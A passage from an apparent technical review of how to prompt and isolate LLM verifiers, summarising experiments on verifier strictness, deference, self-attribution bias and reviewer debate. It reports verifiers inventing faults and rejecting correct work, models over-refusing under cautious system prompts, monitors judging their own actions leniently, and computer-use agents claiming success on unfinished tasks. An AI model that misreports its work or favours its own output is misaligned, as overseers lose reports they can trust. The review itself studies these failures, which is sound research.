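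Some of these gains came with a loss of right answers. On the birthplace questions, the two-step version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. On the category questions, the factored version reduced right answers only from 0.55 to 0.52. Because the verification questions come from the draft, they are unlikely to reveal something the draft left out. And if the model has the fact itself wrong, as with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, it will give the same wrong answer to a separate question.

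Asking the verifier to repair the work makes use of the model's tendency to fill gaps. The verifier may supply a missing argument, but it must list what it added, and the system rejects the work if the additions are substantial. Naik and colleagues' Proof Repair prompt works this way, and it exposed the incomplete case analysis that had passed under the general prompt. The designer must define "substantial" in advance. For a proof, a new case or a changed inequality should count, but a change of notation should not. For code, a reasonable test is whether the edit changes the output on any permitted input.

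Rafi and colleagues use repair to find the step that ruined an agent's run. They ask whether correcting one step, with earlier steps unchanged and later ones free to adjust, would have produced the expected result. This screens out visible mistakes that did no harm. Their full system, which has several other parts, correctly identified the decisive step in 46.0% of automatically generated runs, compared with 37.3% for an earlier system on the same model. Because all of those runs had failed, the result does not show how often asking for repairs leads a model to change work that was already right.

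The last option gives each call a single type of error to look for. The model then has to check every place where that error could occur, whereas with a general question it can stop once the work seems sound overall. Because each call ignores other types of error, the designer needs several calls and a rule for combining their results.

### Twelve prompts for the same proofs

Naik and colleagues ran the most detailed test of varied questions, to find out whether small models lack the ability to find errors or just need better prompts. They took 140 wrong proofs and 60 correct ones from IMO-GradingBench, a collection of model-written proofs graded by human experts. The grades did not include the location of each error, so GPT-5 Mini described the errors using a correct proof and the marking scheme, and the researchers inspected 15 of these descriptions.

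Claude Code, a coding agent, then wrote and revised prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, aiming for at least one prompt that exposed the error in each wrong proof. A prompt counted as successful only if the error the model reported matched the description. Otherwise, a prompt that made the model reject every proof would have scored perfectly.

The search produced 12 prompts that together found 137 of the 140 errors. (The paper's list of contributions gives the number missed as five, not three.) The strictest prompt, Extreme Skeptic, told the model to assume that the proof was wrong and to reject it on any doubt. It found 108 errors, and other prompts found 29 that it had missed, so telling the model to be suspicious was evidently not enough to make it look in the right places.

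The comparison overstates the benefit of variety, because it sets twelve runs against one and the search had tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs. The prompts did carry over to other models to some extent. With them, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B found errors in 137 of the wrong proofs and Qwen3.5-35B found errors in 90, and about 85% of the errors these models named matched the descriptions.

Naik and colleagues also report that two of the prompts, Strict Grader and False Lemma Verifier, disagreed on 51% of the problems. This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because prompts that differ only in strictness can disagree just as often. If one prompt rejected 80% of proofs and another rejected 29%, all of them among the first prompt's 80%, the two would disagree on 51% even though the same proofs were most suspect under both. Strict Grader requires a justification for every nontrivial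 claim, and False Lemma Verifier rejects very little, so much of their disagreement could come from this difference in strictness.

On the full set of 1,000 proofs, the error-hunting prompts rejected up to 37.3% of the correct ones. A system that rejected a proof whenever any prompt objected would reject at least as many correct proofs. In the example of 1,000 code changes, a false-reject rate of 37.3% would mean challenging about 317 of the 850 correct labels to look for the 150 wrong ones.

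Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search, this time for prompts that would accept correct proofs as well as reject wrong ones. The resulting ensemble uses eight distinct prompts in 12 calls: a general grading prompt runs five times, and seven specialized prompts run once each. The ensemble sets the burden of proof by requiring at least eight calls to accept a proof. If all five general calls reject a proof, it cannot reach eight votes. If all five accept it, the ensemble rejects it only when at least five of the seven specialized calls do.

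The second search also changed the skeptic's instructions. The original prompt, Extreme Skeptic, told the model to reject a proof if it had any doubt. Its replacement still tells the model to try hard to find a flaw, but to accept small gaps that a reader could easily fill and to reject only for a specific flaw that cannot be fixed.

With the ensemble, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 14% of wrong proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones on IMO-GradingBench, which includes the proofs from the search. The ensemble also improved results on other collections, such as ProofBench, where Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and on wrong ones) rose from 75.5% to 85.2%. Across the open models, the ensemble reduced both false accepts and false rejects, whereas a change in strictness alone would have reduced one and increased the other.

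Part of this gain could come from repetition, because 12 votes are steadier than one. To test this, Naik and colleagues ran the best single prompt 12 times and gave it an advantage by choosing its voting threshold with hindsight. Both models they tested, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, were still less accurate and less consistent with the repeated prompt than with the varied ones, on average across the three collections. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt worked only about as well as the ordinary prompt, so the separate calls seem to matter.

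This is good evidence that asking different questions helps in a way that repeating one question does not. Naik and colleagues think the reason is that votes from different prompts are less correlated, but the ablation measured accuracy and consistency, not correlation. The ensemble was also tuned as a set over 30 rounds, so some of its advantage may come from better prompts rather than more varied ones.

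### Detection or strictness

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, provide a clear example in which one change of question improved detection and the next mostly added strictness. They used explanations of moral judgments about images, some clean and others with a planted fault, and gave a model judge three versions of the question:

| Question | Clean explanations rejected | Missing premises found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
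|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a factual or logical error? | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Which of these three defined errors is present, if any? | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| The same, with an instruction to look for missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the three types of error for the judge raised detection of missing premises from 31% to 79% with no extra false alarms, which implies that sensitivity to them (d') rose from about 0.3 to 1.6. When the judge was told to look specifically for missing premises, it found a few more, but false alarms on clean explanations rose from 20% to 50%, and d' fell to about 1.3. The judge also missed more of the other two types, which suggests that it was reporting missing premises whether or not there were any.

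Repeating a question helped much less than improving it. In a separate test, Park and colleagues ran the verifier five times on each of 50 explanations with a missing premise. It detected the omission in 28.4% of calls. If the calls had been independent, about 81% of the omissions would have been detected at least once in five calls, but only 42% were.

The planted faults make the second question look better than it would in practice, because the question listed exactly the three types of fault that Park and colleagues had planted. They acknowledge that this is circular and that a designer can list only the errors he or she already suspects. The table of joint errors is a partial remedy.

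Telling a verifier how many errors to expect is a worse idea. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages by English learners, each with three to seven marked errors, and varied the number of errors claimed in the prompt. When the claimed number rose by four, from two below the true number to two above it, the four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors. The two Gemini models' counts barely changed, but they were too low under every prompt.

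Most of the extra reports did not identify additional real errors. In a follow-up with 83 passages, stating the true number of errors raised a score for matching that number by 0.22 on average, but raised a score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the number as six, it reported the same error and five that did not exist, including four supposed stray spaces before punctuation marks.

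Telling the models only that a passage contained errors had a much smaller effect. It significantly changed the count for only two of the six models, by about 0.6 errors. But every passage contained errors, so Yang's experiment does not show how the same statement would affect a verifier reading error-free work.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models descriptions of programming tasks, each with either a correct or a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. Under the direct prompt, the model had to answer only yes or no. Under the fuller prompt, a model that answered no also had to explain the problem and fix the code. The table shows results for the 164 tasks of the HumanEval benchmark. d' and c (the verifier's strictness, where lower means stricter) are calculated from the published error rates, with a standard correction for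 rates of zero.

| Model | False accepts, direct → full | False rejects, direct → full | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% → 0% | 26% → 73% | 2.6 → 2.1 | −0.6 → −1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% → 0.6% | 26% → 36% | 2.6 → 2.7 | −0.6 → −1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% → 5.5% | 26% → 34% | 2.0 → 2.0 | −0.4 → −0.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7% → 4.9% | 36% → 49% | 1.8 → 1.7 | −0.6 → −0.8 |
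| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% → 6.1% | 57% → 84% | 0.8 → 0.5 | −0.6 → −1.3 |

All five models became stricter with the fuller prompt, but none became clearly better at telling good code from bad. For GPT-4o, the fuller prompt prevented 4 false accepts and caused 77 more false rejects. The changes in d' were small enough that a handful of programs could have produced them. The direct prompt already caught most of the bugs, so this test had little room to show better detection. The fuller prompt might have improved detection on harder bugs.

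The order of the fuller prompt probably matters. It asks for the verdict first, so the explanation comes too late to inform the verdict. It also asks for further work only when the answer is "no", which may suggest to the model that "no" is the expected answer. Naik and colleagues' standard prompt asks for the analysis first. Jin and Chen's result is a good reason to avoid their fuller prompt, but it does not show that every request for an explanation or a repair leads to over-correction. Several of the models are also old, and models that reason at length before answering may react differently.

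Of the 4,190 reasons the models gave when they over-corrected and rejected correct code, 48.2% were claims that the logic was wrong, often without a case that anyone could test. Another 14.1% were based on a requirement that the task did not contain, 13.2% were alleged boundary mistakes (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and 11.7% came from misreading the task. Complaints about style or speed were comparatively rare. Jin and Chen propose testing the suggested fix by running the original and the revised code, which would show that many of these objections are unfounded.

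Stronger models can over-correct as well. Naik and colleagues tried three general prompts, one of which demands a strict check of each step. That prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 percentage points at the high reasoning setting, and it made models reject many more correct proofs. They suggest that a model working step by step may overlook a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) offers the related hypothesis that a verifier finds more to doubt in work with more steps, so it rejects more without necessarily detecting more errors.

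*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separated strictness from detection on a larger scale, though for a different task. The study measured how 13 models decided whether to refuse a request under eight kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. The kind of prompt accounted for 28.6% of the variation in strictness (c) that other factors left unexplained, but only 8.0% of the corresponding variation in detection (d'). All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering.

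The instructions also varied in how explicit they were. The most explicit version added a rule for doubtful cases, such as refusing by default. Average response bias (c) fell from 0.51 with vague instructions to 0.36 with this version, while sensitivity (d') did not change significantly.

These results probably transfer to the parts of a verifier's prompt that set its tone and its default. "If you have any doubt, reject" serves the same purpose as "if you are unsure, refuse" and is likely to have the same effect. The results transfer less well to questions that make a model produce something new, such as an input that breaks a program. Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts mainly told the models what to prioritize when reading a request. None asked a model to search for such an input, which might uncover a fault the model would otherwise miss. The study also tested each frontier model on only 28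 to 30 requests, so the evidence for those models is limited.

### Assuming that the first estimate was wrong

Psychologists have tried a similar approach on people, which Herzog and Hertwig (2009) called dialectical bootstrapping. A person makes an estimate, such as the year of a historical event, then assumes it is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and uses those reasons to make a second estimate. The average of the two tends to be closer to the truth than the first estimate, and the improvement is larger than when the person simply estimates twice.

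Averaging two estimates can help even when the second is worse than the first. Suppose the true date is 1800 and the estimates are 1770 and 1850. The second is further off, but the average, 1810, is closer than either. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors, the average is closer than the first estimate whenever e₂/e₁ lies between −3 and 1. The second estimate can therefore be up to three times as far off as the first if it errs on the other side. Assuming that the first estimate was wrong helps because it makes an error in the opposite direction more likely.

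Verdicts of "sound" or "defective" can't be averaged, so if the second pass replaces the first verdict with a worse one, it only does harm. The instruction to look for reasons why the first answer might be wrong carries over from the human case, and so does the idea of combining the two answers instead of trusting the later one. For example, an item could get a further check if the two verdicts disagree.

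The evidence on whether models benefit from making several estimates is discouraging, but it does not test this method directly. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five weighted estimates in a single reply. Of 45 planned tests, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one of those effects was large enough to matter by the study's own standard, and it increased error. In a later experiment, asking the model to weight its estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points, though recalculating the average with or without the weights made almost no difference. Each estimate in a reply can depend on the ones before it, and the prompt did not tell the model to assume it had been wrong. A closer test would request the second estimate in a separate call and tell the model to assume the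 first was wrong.

### Choosing a question and noticing when it fails

The choice of question should start from the errors that both passes missed. Working backwards suits calculation slips, separate questions suit wrong facts, and a search for counterexamples suits false general claims. For gaps in an argument, the designer can ask the verifier to repair the argument or include missing premises in a list of defined error types. If the first pass tends to solve a different problem from the one it received, the verifier should write down what the task requires before it reads the answer. When the missed errors follow no pattern, a list of several error types is safer than one narrow question, because Park and colleagues' judge did worse on all other error types when its prompt singled out one.

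The instruction should make it as easy to report no fault as to report one. It should not specify a number of errors, presume that there is at least one, or require extra work only after a rejection. The verifier should give its evidence before its verdict, and the instruction should list the kinds of evidence that would justify a rejection: a failing input, a false step or an edit that changes the result. Each question should have its own call.

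Invented faults are the clearest sign that the verifier was asked a bad question. It may object to something the task never required, call the logic wrong without giving a case in which it fails, or propose a repair that leaves the program's behavior unchanged. The number of faults it reports may also depend more on the prompt than on the work, as in Yang's experiment. These problems are easiest to see on work known to be correct, where every reported fault is a false alarm. Some show up only when someone reads the verifier's reasons, because it can reject a wrong proof for a reason unrelated to the actual error. Naik and colleagues' matching rule guards against this, and a designer can apply it to a sample of rejections.

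Before adopting a new question, the designer should compare it with the old one at equal false-alarm rates. Both questions should get the same number of model calls, so that any gain does not come from repetition.

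## Hiding the first pass's reasoning from the verifier

A better question helps only if the verifier works out its own answer to it. If the prompt also contains the first pass's verdict and reasons, the verifier can follow the same reasoning to the same mistake. A designer can leave that material out, but hiding it has costs as well as benefits:

| What the verifier could see | What hiding it protects against | What hiding it costs |
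|---|---|---|
| The conversation that produced the work | Treating the work as its own, or inheriting an early misreading | The verifier loses requirements that the user added along the way |
| The first pass's reasoning | Following the same faulty step | The verifier must reconstruct the argument and can't point to the step that failed |
| The verdict | Agreeing by default | The verifier can't respond to a specific claim, such as an alleged bug |
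| The first pass's confidence | Yielding to a confident error | Little, because the system can still use it to choose which items need a second check |
| The account of checks made | Trusting checks that never happened, or rejecting work because it can't confirm them | The verifier may repeat good checks and can't expose false claims about them |
| Authorship | Going easy on its own work | Almost nothing |

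A designer can hide the first pass's reasoning only when it is separate from the work being checked. A proof consists of its reasoning, so the verifier has to read that reasoning.

A verifier that defers to the first verdict may look just as accurate as one that does not. Suppose a second pass would judge the 1,000 code changes with 85% accuracy, independently of the first. If it is shown the first pass's labels, it adopts the label in 40% of the cases where it would have disagreed. On average, it then repeats 73.5 of the 150 wrong labels, up from 22.5, but overturns only 76.5 right labels, down from 127.5. Its accuracy is still 85%, but the error correlation, φ, rises from 0 to 0.4. When the two passes have equal error rates and the deference is random, φ equals the rate of deference. Real verifiers probably defer more when the case is unclear, so a developer has to measure the effect by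 running the same items with and without the label.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) informally reports deference in an earlier pilot. Song chained a worker, a verifier and a director, and the later stages, which could see the earlier conclusions, only confirmed them. This was a pilot described in a preprint without peer review, so it is a reason to test for deference but not an estimate of how common it is.

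### Work in the model's own turn

A chat model may judge the same work differently depending on whether it appears in a user's turn or in one of the model's own. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), the test that Han cites, Tsui found that models often missed errors in their own output but caught the same errors in outside input. Tsui calls this difference a "self-correction blind spot". The gap averaged 64.5% across models that do not reason at length before answering. It was smaller for two commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

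Tsui also found the gap with errors that models had made themselves in mathematics and factual answers, so it is not just a result of planting errors. The models seem able to correct these errors but don't. When the error came from outside, they wrote 179.5% more words that signal a correction on one set of problems and 73.6% more on another. Models also made more corrections when they were forced to continue their own output with a word such as "But" or "However". Models trained to reason at length often write such words unprompted, so the gap may be smaller for them.

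*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) extends the finding to ten frontier models that judged, for example, whether code was correct, whether to approve a code change and whether an agent had leaked information. The models often rated the same action more favorably when it appeared in their own turn than in an ordinary request for a rating. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated and much weaker or absent for actions by people or other models. This is another reason not to test a verifier on a fixed collection of other models' work.

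Naming the author seems to matter much less than where the work appears. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, quote the finding from *Self-Attribution Bias* that telling a monitor that an action is its own does not by itself produce the bias. In their own tests, attributing a repair to the model or to another model changed the false-reject rate by less than half a percentage point. Removing a line such as "you wrote this" is therefore unlikely to help much if the work stays in the model's own turn. Starting a new conversation and putting the work in the user's message is better.

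### Fresh sessions, second looks and other models

The largest direct test of this advice found less benefit than one would expect. Song ran 900 review sessions on 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the artifacts and, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each. Claude reviewed them in four settings, and three models from other developers reviewed them with and without the user's original request.

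In the table, precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines the two. The figures exclude one unreliable run and 14 failed calls.

| Reviewer | What it saw | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | Artifact and conversation | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Claude, second look in the same session | The same, plus its first review | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |
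| Claude, fresh session | Artifact | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude, fresh session as a sub-agent | Artifact and request | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact and request | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact and request | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
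| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact and request | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |

The fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than the same session, and the difference was not statistically significant. It didn't find more errors, but it made slightly fewer reports that matched no error. It didn't find different errors either. A fresh and a same-session review shared 59.9% of the errors that either found, about as much as two reviews under identical conditions. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song's earlier paper on the same data, had reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions, but the statistical test behind that claim used only the first of three runs.

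The design may explain why the fresh session helped so little. The planted errors came from separate sessions, so the original conversation did not contain the reasoning that led to them and had little in it to mislead the reviewer. If the self-attribution bias is strongest for what a model has just generated, planted errors are a poor way to test for it. Song's result is good evidence that a fresh session doesn't make a model better at reviewing in general, but much weaker evidence on whether it helps a model find its own mistakes.

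The second look in the same session was the only condition that differed significantly from the fresh session. Its prompt thanked the model, told it that something might have been missed, and asked it to focus on parts it had not mentioned before. This wording comes close to implying that errors remain, and nearly four in five of the resulting reports matched no planted error. However, the low F1 exaggerates the failure, because a reviewer that followed the instruction and did not repeat its earlier findings would lose credit for them.

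A fairer comparison counts the errors found by both reviews together. In the first run, two reviews in one session found 53 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews found 64. But other pairs of fresh reviews found as few as 45, so a second review in the same session may add as much as another fresh review. The stronger objection to it is the number of false alarms. Song's earlier work also reported that a second round increased false alarms by 62% without finding more errors.

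Whether to show the verifier the original request is a separate decision, because the request comes from the user and helps define what counts as correct. Hiding the request changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the Flash gain falls to +0.9 if failed calls are counted as reviews that found nothing.

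The differences are larger within individual kinds of work than on average. GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% on code with the request and 29.8% without it, but on presentation scripts it scored 15.4% with the request and 25.8% without. With ten artifacts of each kind, these differences could be noise. The result for code is at least plausible, because a function can work perfectly and still not do what the user asked for.

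The case for hiding the question is stronger when the verifier has a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges responses that contained no solution and asked whether each matched the reference. Removing the question cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-accept rate from 87.6% to 0% on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own answer instead of with the response. A verifier without a reference answer usually needs the question, so the result doesn't apply to most second passes.

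Song found that two reviews caught more errors when they came from different models than when they came from separate sessions of the same model. All the reviews used the artifact-only prompt. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0.

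Much of this gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. By itself, it found 64 errors in the same run, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the artifacts where every session succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference is 4.1 percentage points, with an interval of −2.1 to 10.3, so it could be zero. The experiment can't separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a more capable one.

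The two models were not independent either. Both missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been unrelated, which gives a correlation (φ) of about 0.31. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, found only two more errors. When Song repeated the comparison using published results from early-2024 models on another benchmark, mixed pairs and same-model pairs found almost the same number of errors.

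A small security audit in the same paper compared changing the model with changing the question. Three models each examined two C libraries from the viewpoints of an attacker, a defender and a software architect. On average, 23% of findings overlapped when the same model took two viewpoints, and 15% when two models took the same viewpoint. This suggests that a new question can produce nearly as much variety as a new model. But nobody checked whether the findings were real defects, and overlap would also be very low if two reviewers invented different faults.

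All these results come from one author, and the Claude baselines are hard to verify because Song has no raw model output for them. Song also excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Including that run would lower the same-session score from 27.1% to 24.5% and make the fresh session look better by comparison. A program matched reports to errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted what they found. Song discloses all of this, but the differences of two or three points in the table are too small to guide a design.

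### Accounts of checking and the verifier's strictness

First passes often include a description of the checks they made, and a long, confident description might make the verifier check less carefully. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this with five models and 19 restaurant recommendations. In one case, the user wanted a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. Each wrong recommendation broke exactly one requirement, and a customer review in the prompt revealed the problem.

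The recommendation and the customer reviews stayed the same while the description of the checks changed. One version had no description, one had a four-step summary, and one went through each requirement in detail. A fourth version added a claim to have rechecked one requirement, which was the one the restaurant failed when the recommendation was wrong. In half of the trials, each review also had a label naming the restaurant it described.

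The models did not become careless. They rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations under every version, and nearly always named the right fault. But three of them rejected many more correct recommendations when the description was longer:

| Model | False rejects, unlabelled reviews: no description → longest | False rejects, labelled reviews: no description → longest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
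| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

Across all five models with unlabelled reviews, the criterion, c, fell from −0.94 to −1.58, meaning the models became stricter, while d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Two Claude Opus models changed much less. With unlabelled reviews, their false-reject rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and neither trend was statistically significant.

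The models' stated reasons suggest how this happens. In about 60% of false rejects without labels, the models said they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, they never gave that reason. In about half of the remaining false rejects, they treated a requirement as failed because no review confirmed it. Both reasons fit the paper's hypothesis that more steps give a verifier more to doubt. Qwen3-next-80B was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100 on average) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9).

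Labelling each piece of evidence with what it describes is therefore easy and worthwhile. Removing or shortening the description also looks sensible for models that react to it. *Beyond Accuracy* calculates that showing the detailed description is better than showing none only if a false accept is about 15 times as harmful as a false reject. But the evidence needed to catch each error was always in the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether a false claim of "I tested this" would stop a verifier from looking for an error that takes effort to find. That risk is the main reason to hide such claims.

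Earlier work on a different item in the same conversation can also shift a verifier's strictness. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had three open models check mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct, so every reported error was a false alarm. Before some checks, the conversation contained an exchange in which the model audited another solution and then repaired it. In the control condition, it contained a similarly long exchange about a task other than auditing.

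The earlier audit and repair lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of three models and five instruction wordings. Mazaheri and Mazaheri added solutions with known errors to find out whether the models had become better judges or only more lenient. Compared with checks that had no earlier exchange, the criterion was more lenient in all 15 combinations, and the change was significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. No combination showed a significant change in d', which measures how well a model tells correct solutions from flawed ones. However, the test was only half as sensitive to changes in d' as to changes in the criterion, and most of the estimated changes in d' were positive, so a small improvement is possible.

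Becoming more lenient happened to help these models. Balanced accuracy rose slightly in all 15 combinations, though significantly in only six. One author read 50 of one model's false alarms and judged 41 of them simply wrong. In one, the model agreed that a multiplication was correct but objected that its "unit isolation is logically inconsistent". When two of the models reasoned before answering, they raised far fewer false alarms even without the earlier exchange. Adding the exchange still lowered their false-alarm rate by a little over one point, but balanced accuracy did not improve.

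The direction of the shift is hard to predict. One of the three models became even more lenient after an audit that had found an error, although one might expect finding an error to make a model look harder for the next one. In another model, which the authors had excluded because it hardly responded to changes in framing, false alarms rose by 1.6 points. The study tested only open models, on a single benchmark.

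Each item is best checked in a new conversation, because a verifier that works through a queue in one conversation may apply a different standard to the fiftieth code change than to the first. A developer who measured its error rates on single items would not notice the difference. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested only one earlier exchange, so it is unclear how far a long queue would shift the standard.

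### When reviewers share their findings

Complete isolation is not always best. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) compared reviewers that exchange arguments with reviewers that work alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote programs for 105 tasks, other calls to the same model reviewed them, and the call that wrote each program then revised it. In Qiu and Gill's method, a reviewer writes a review and a critic challenges it. The two exchange arguments until they agree or reach the five-round limit, and neither may edit the code during the exchange.

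After revision, 87% of the programs passed their tests. The best method without such an exchange used three separate reviewers and a fourth call to combine their reviews, and it reached 82%. (The text also gives this figure as 85%, which would reduce the gain to two points.) A single reviewer led to 77% and two separate reviewers to 75%, no better than the 77% with no review. These results suggest that having a critic examine the review can help more than adding reviewers, but 87% and 82% differ by only five programs. The methods also allowed different numbers of rounds, so extra work may explain part of the gain.

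The same exchange did badly when Qiu and Gill measured the reviews themselves, by comparing the models' comments with those of human reviewers on 100 real code changes. The interacting pair had an F1 of 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer and about 0.50 for each method that used several separate reviewers. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic accepted the dismissal. In another, the critic endorsed the reviewer's vague suspicions and added one of its own.

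Qiu and Gill then changed the rules of the exchange. The critic had to agree, cite code that contradicted the reviewer, or state a concern that it could not yet support. If the critic stated a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the alleged bug. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of any method. Qiu and Gill found the problem and tested the solution on the same 100 code changes, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

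A third test, on 500 problems from real software projects, shows that the exchange can help or hurt. The interacting pair helped solve 75.2% of the problems, compared with 72.6% for the separate reviewers and 71.6% with no review, but used about 4.5 times as much text as no review. On one problem, the critic corrected the reviewer, and the resulting patch fixed the cause of a bug, while the other methods fixed only its symptom. On another, the reviewer worried about a use of the program that nobody had asked for. The critic did not challenge this concern, and the unnecessary changes that followed made the tests fail.

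None of this is a reason to show the reviewer the reasoning behind the code. In the programming test, the reviewer and the critic received the task and the code but not the first call's reasoning. The critic also received the review, which it needed in order to decide whether the alleged bugs were real. Hiding all earlier analysis therefore makes sense for a verifier that judges the work afresh, but not for one that must decide whether a particular objection holds.

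### Revealing information in stages

Forensic examiners have a procedure that allows for both kinds of judgment. In linear sequential unmasking, a fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print, which might otherwise lead the examiner to see matching features in a smudge. After seeing the suspect's print, the examiner can revise the description but has to record the change.

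A second pass can follow the same order. The verifier first receives only the task and the artifact, then answers its question with evidence and a provisional verdict. The system saves this answer so that it can't be changed later. If the verdict matches the first pass's, the check can end. If not, another call receives both sets of findings and tries to settle the disagreement by citing evidence in the artifact. Rafi and colleagues' system uses a similar order: it writes down how a task should go before it reads what the agent did.

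The later call should run in a new conversation. If it continued the verifier's conversation, the provisional verdict would appear in the model's own turn, and the model could be reluctant to abandon a verdict it attributes to itself. The two sets of findings should appear in random order, without their authors or confidence scores, and with each piece of evidence labelled. The rule from Qiu and Gill's second version is also useful here, because under it a confident reply without evidence doesn't settle the matter. Descriptions of earlier checks can stay hidden unless the disagreement depends on one of them, in which case it is better to show that check's actual output.

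In the example of two independent passes over the 1,000 code changes, the later call would run on about a quarter of the changes. It would never run on changes where both passes made the same mistake. Staging preserves the independence of the first judgment but can't make that judgment more independent.

None of the experiments above tested this procedure on language models, so a developer should treat it as a proposal to test. The developer can use the saved verdicts to measure how often the two passes err together before either influences the other, and compare them with the final verdicts to count how many errors the disclosure corrected and how many it introduced. If the later call sides with the first pass almost as often when the first pass is wrong as when it is right, seeing the first pass's findings has brought back the deference that the staging was meant to prevent.

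## Giving the verifier evidence the first pass did not have

A verifier with a good question and no view of the first pass's reasoning can still fail if its input lacks the fact that decides the case. Suppose a proposed change to a shop's billing code deletes the line that divides each price by 100. A comment explains that the price column in the database now holds dollars instead of cents. The comment is false, but nothing in either pass's input shows this. The first pass labels the change "sound", which would be right if the comment were true. The second pass starts in a new conversation, without the label or the reasons for it, and looks for an input that makes the code fail. It tries a price of 20, finds that the customer pays $20, and reports no failing input, so the wrong label remains.

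The database also has a migration log, which lists changes to its structure and contents and shows the conversion to dollars as pending. If the verifier gets this one record along with the same question, it can try a price the database holds, 2000 cents, see that the customer would pay $2,000 for a $20 item, and reject the label.

Rewording the question could not have achieved this. The change and its comment would read the same if someone had already run the conversion and the change were sound, so a verifier that reads only the text has to treat the two cases alike. Its hit rate on them therefore equals its false-alarm rate, and d' is zero whatever the prompt. Suppose the first pass labels 80 such changes "sound" and the conversion is still pending for 40 of them. A text-only verifier strict enough to reject all 80 corrects 40 labels but makes the 40 correct ones wrong, while a verifier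 with the log can get all 80 right. Aksu's limit on what any number of verifiers can achieve applies only while they work from the same evidence.

Other facts are in the input but hard to extract. A model might work out a program's output by reading its code, for example, but running the program is more reliable. Adding an unrelated log would lengthen the prompt without helping, and it might make the model stricter, as longer descriptions of checks did in *Beyond Accuracy*.

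### Screens, source code and saved state

Computer-use agents operate software by clicking and typing as a person would, and they sometimes report success on tasks they did not complete. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects the machine, including its saved state, after the agent stops. In one case, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two comparison verifiers wrongly passed the run, but the application's media store showed the mistake. In another case, both comparison verifiers wrongly failed a run in which the agent had queued items in the right order, which only the playback database could confirm.

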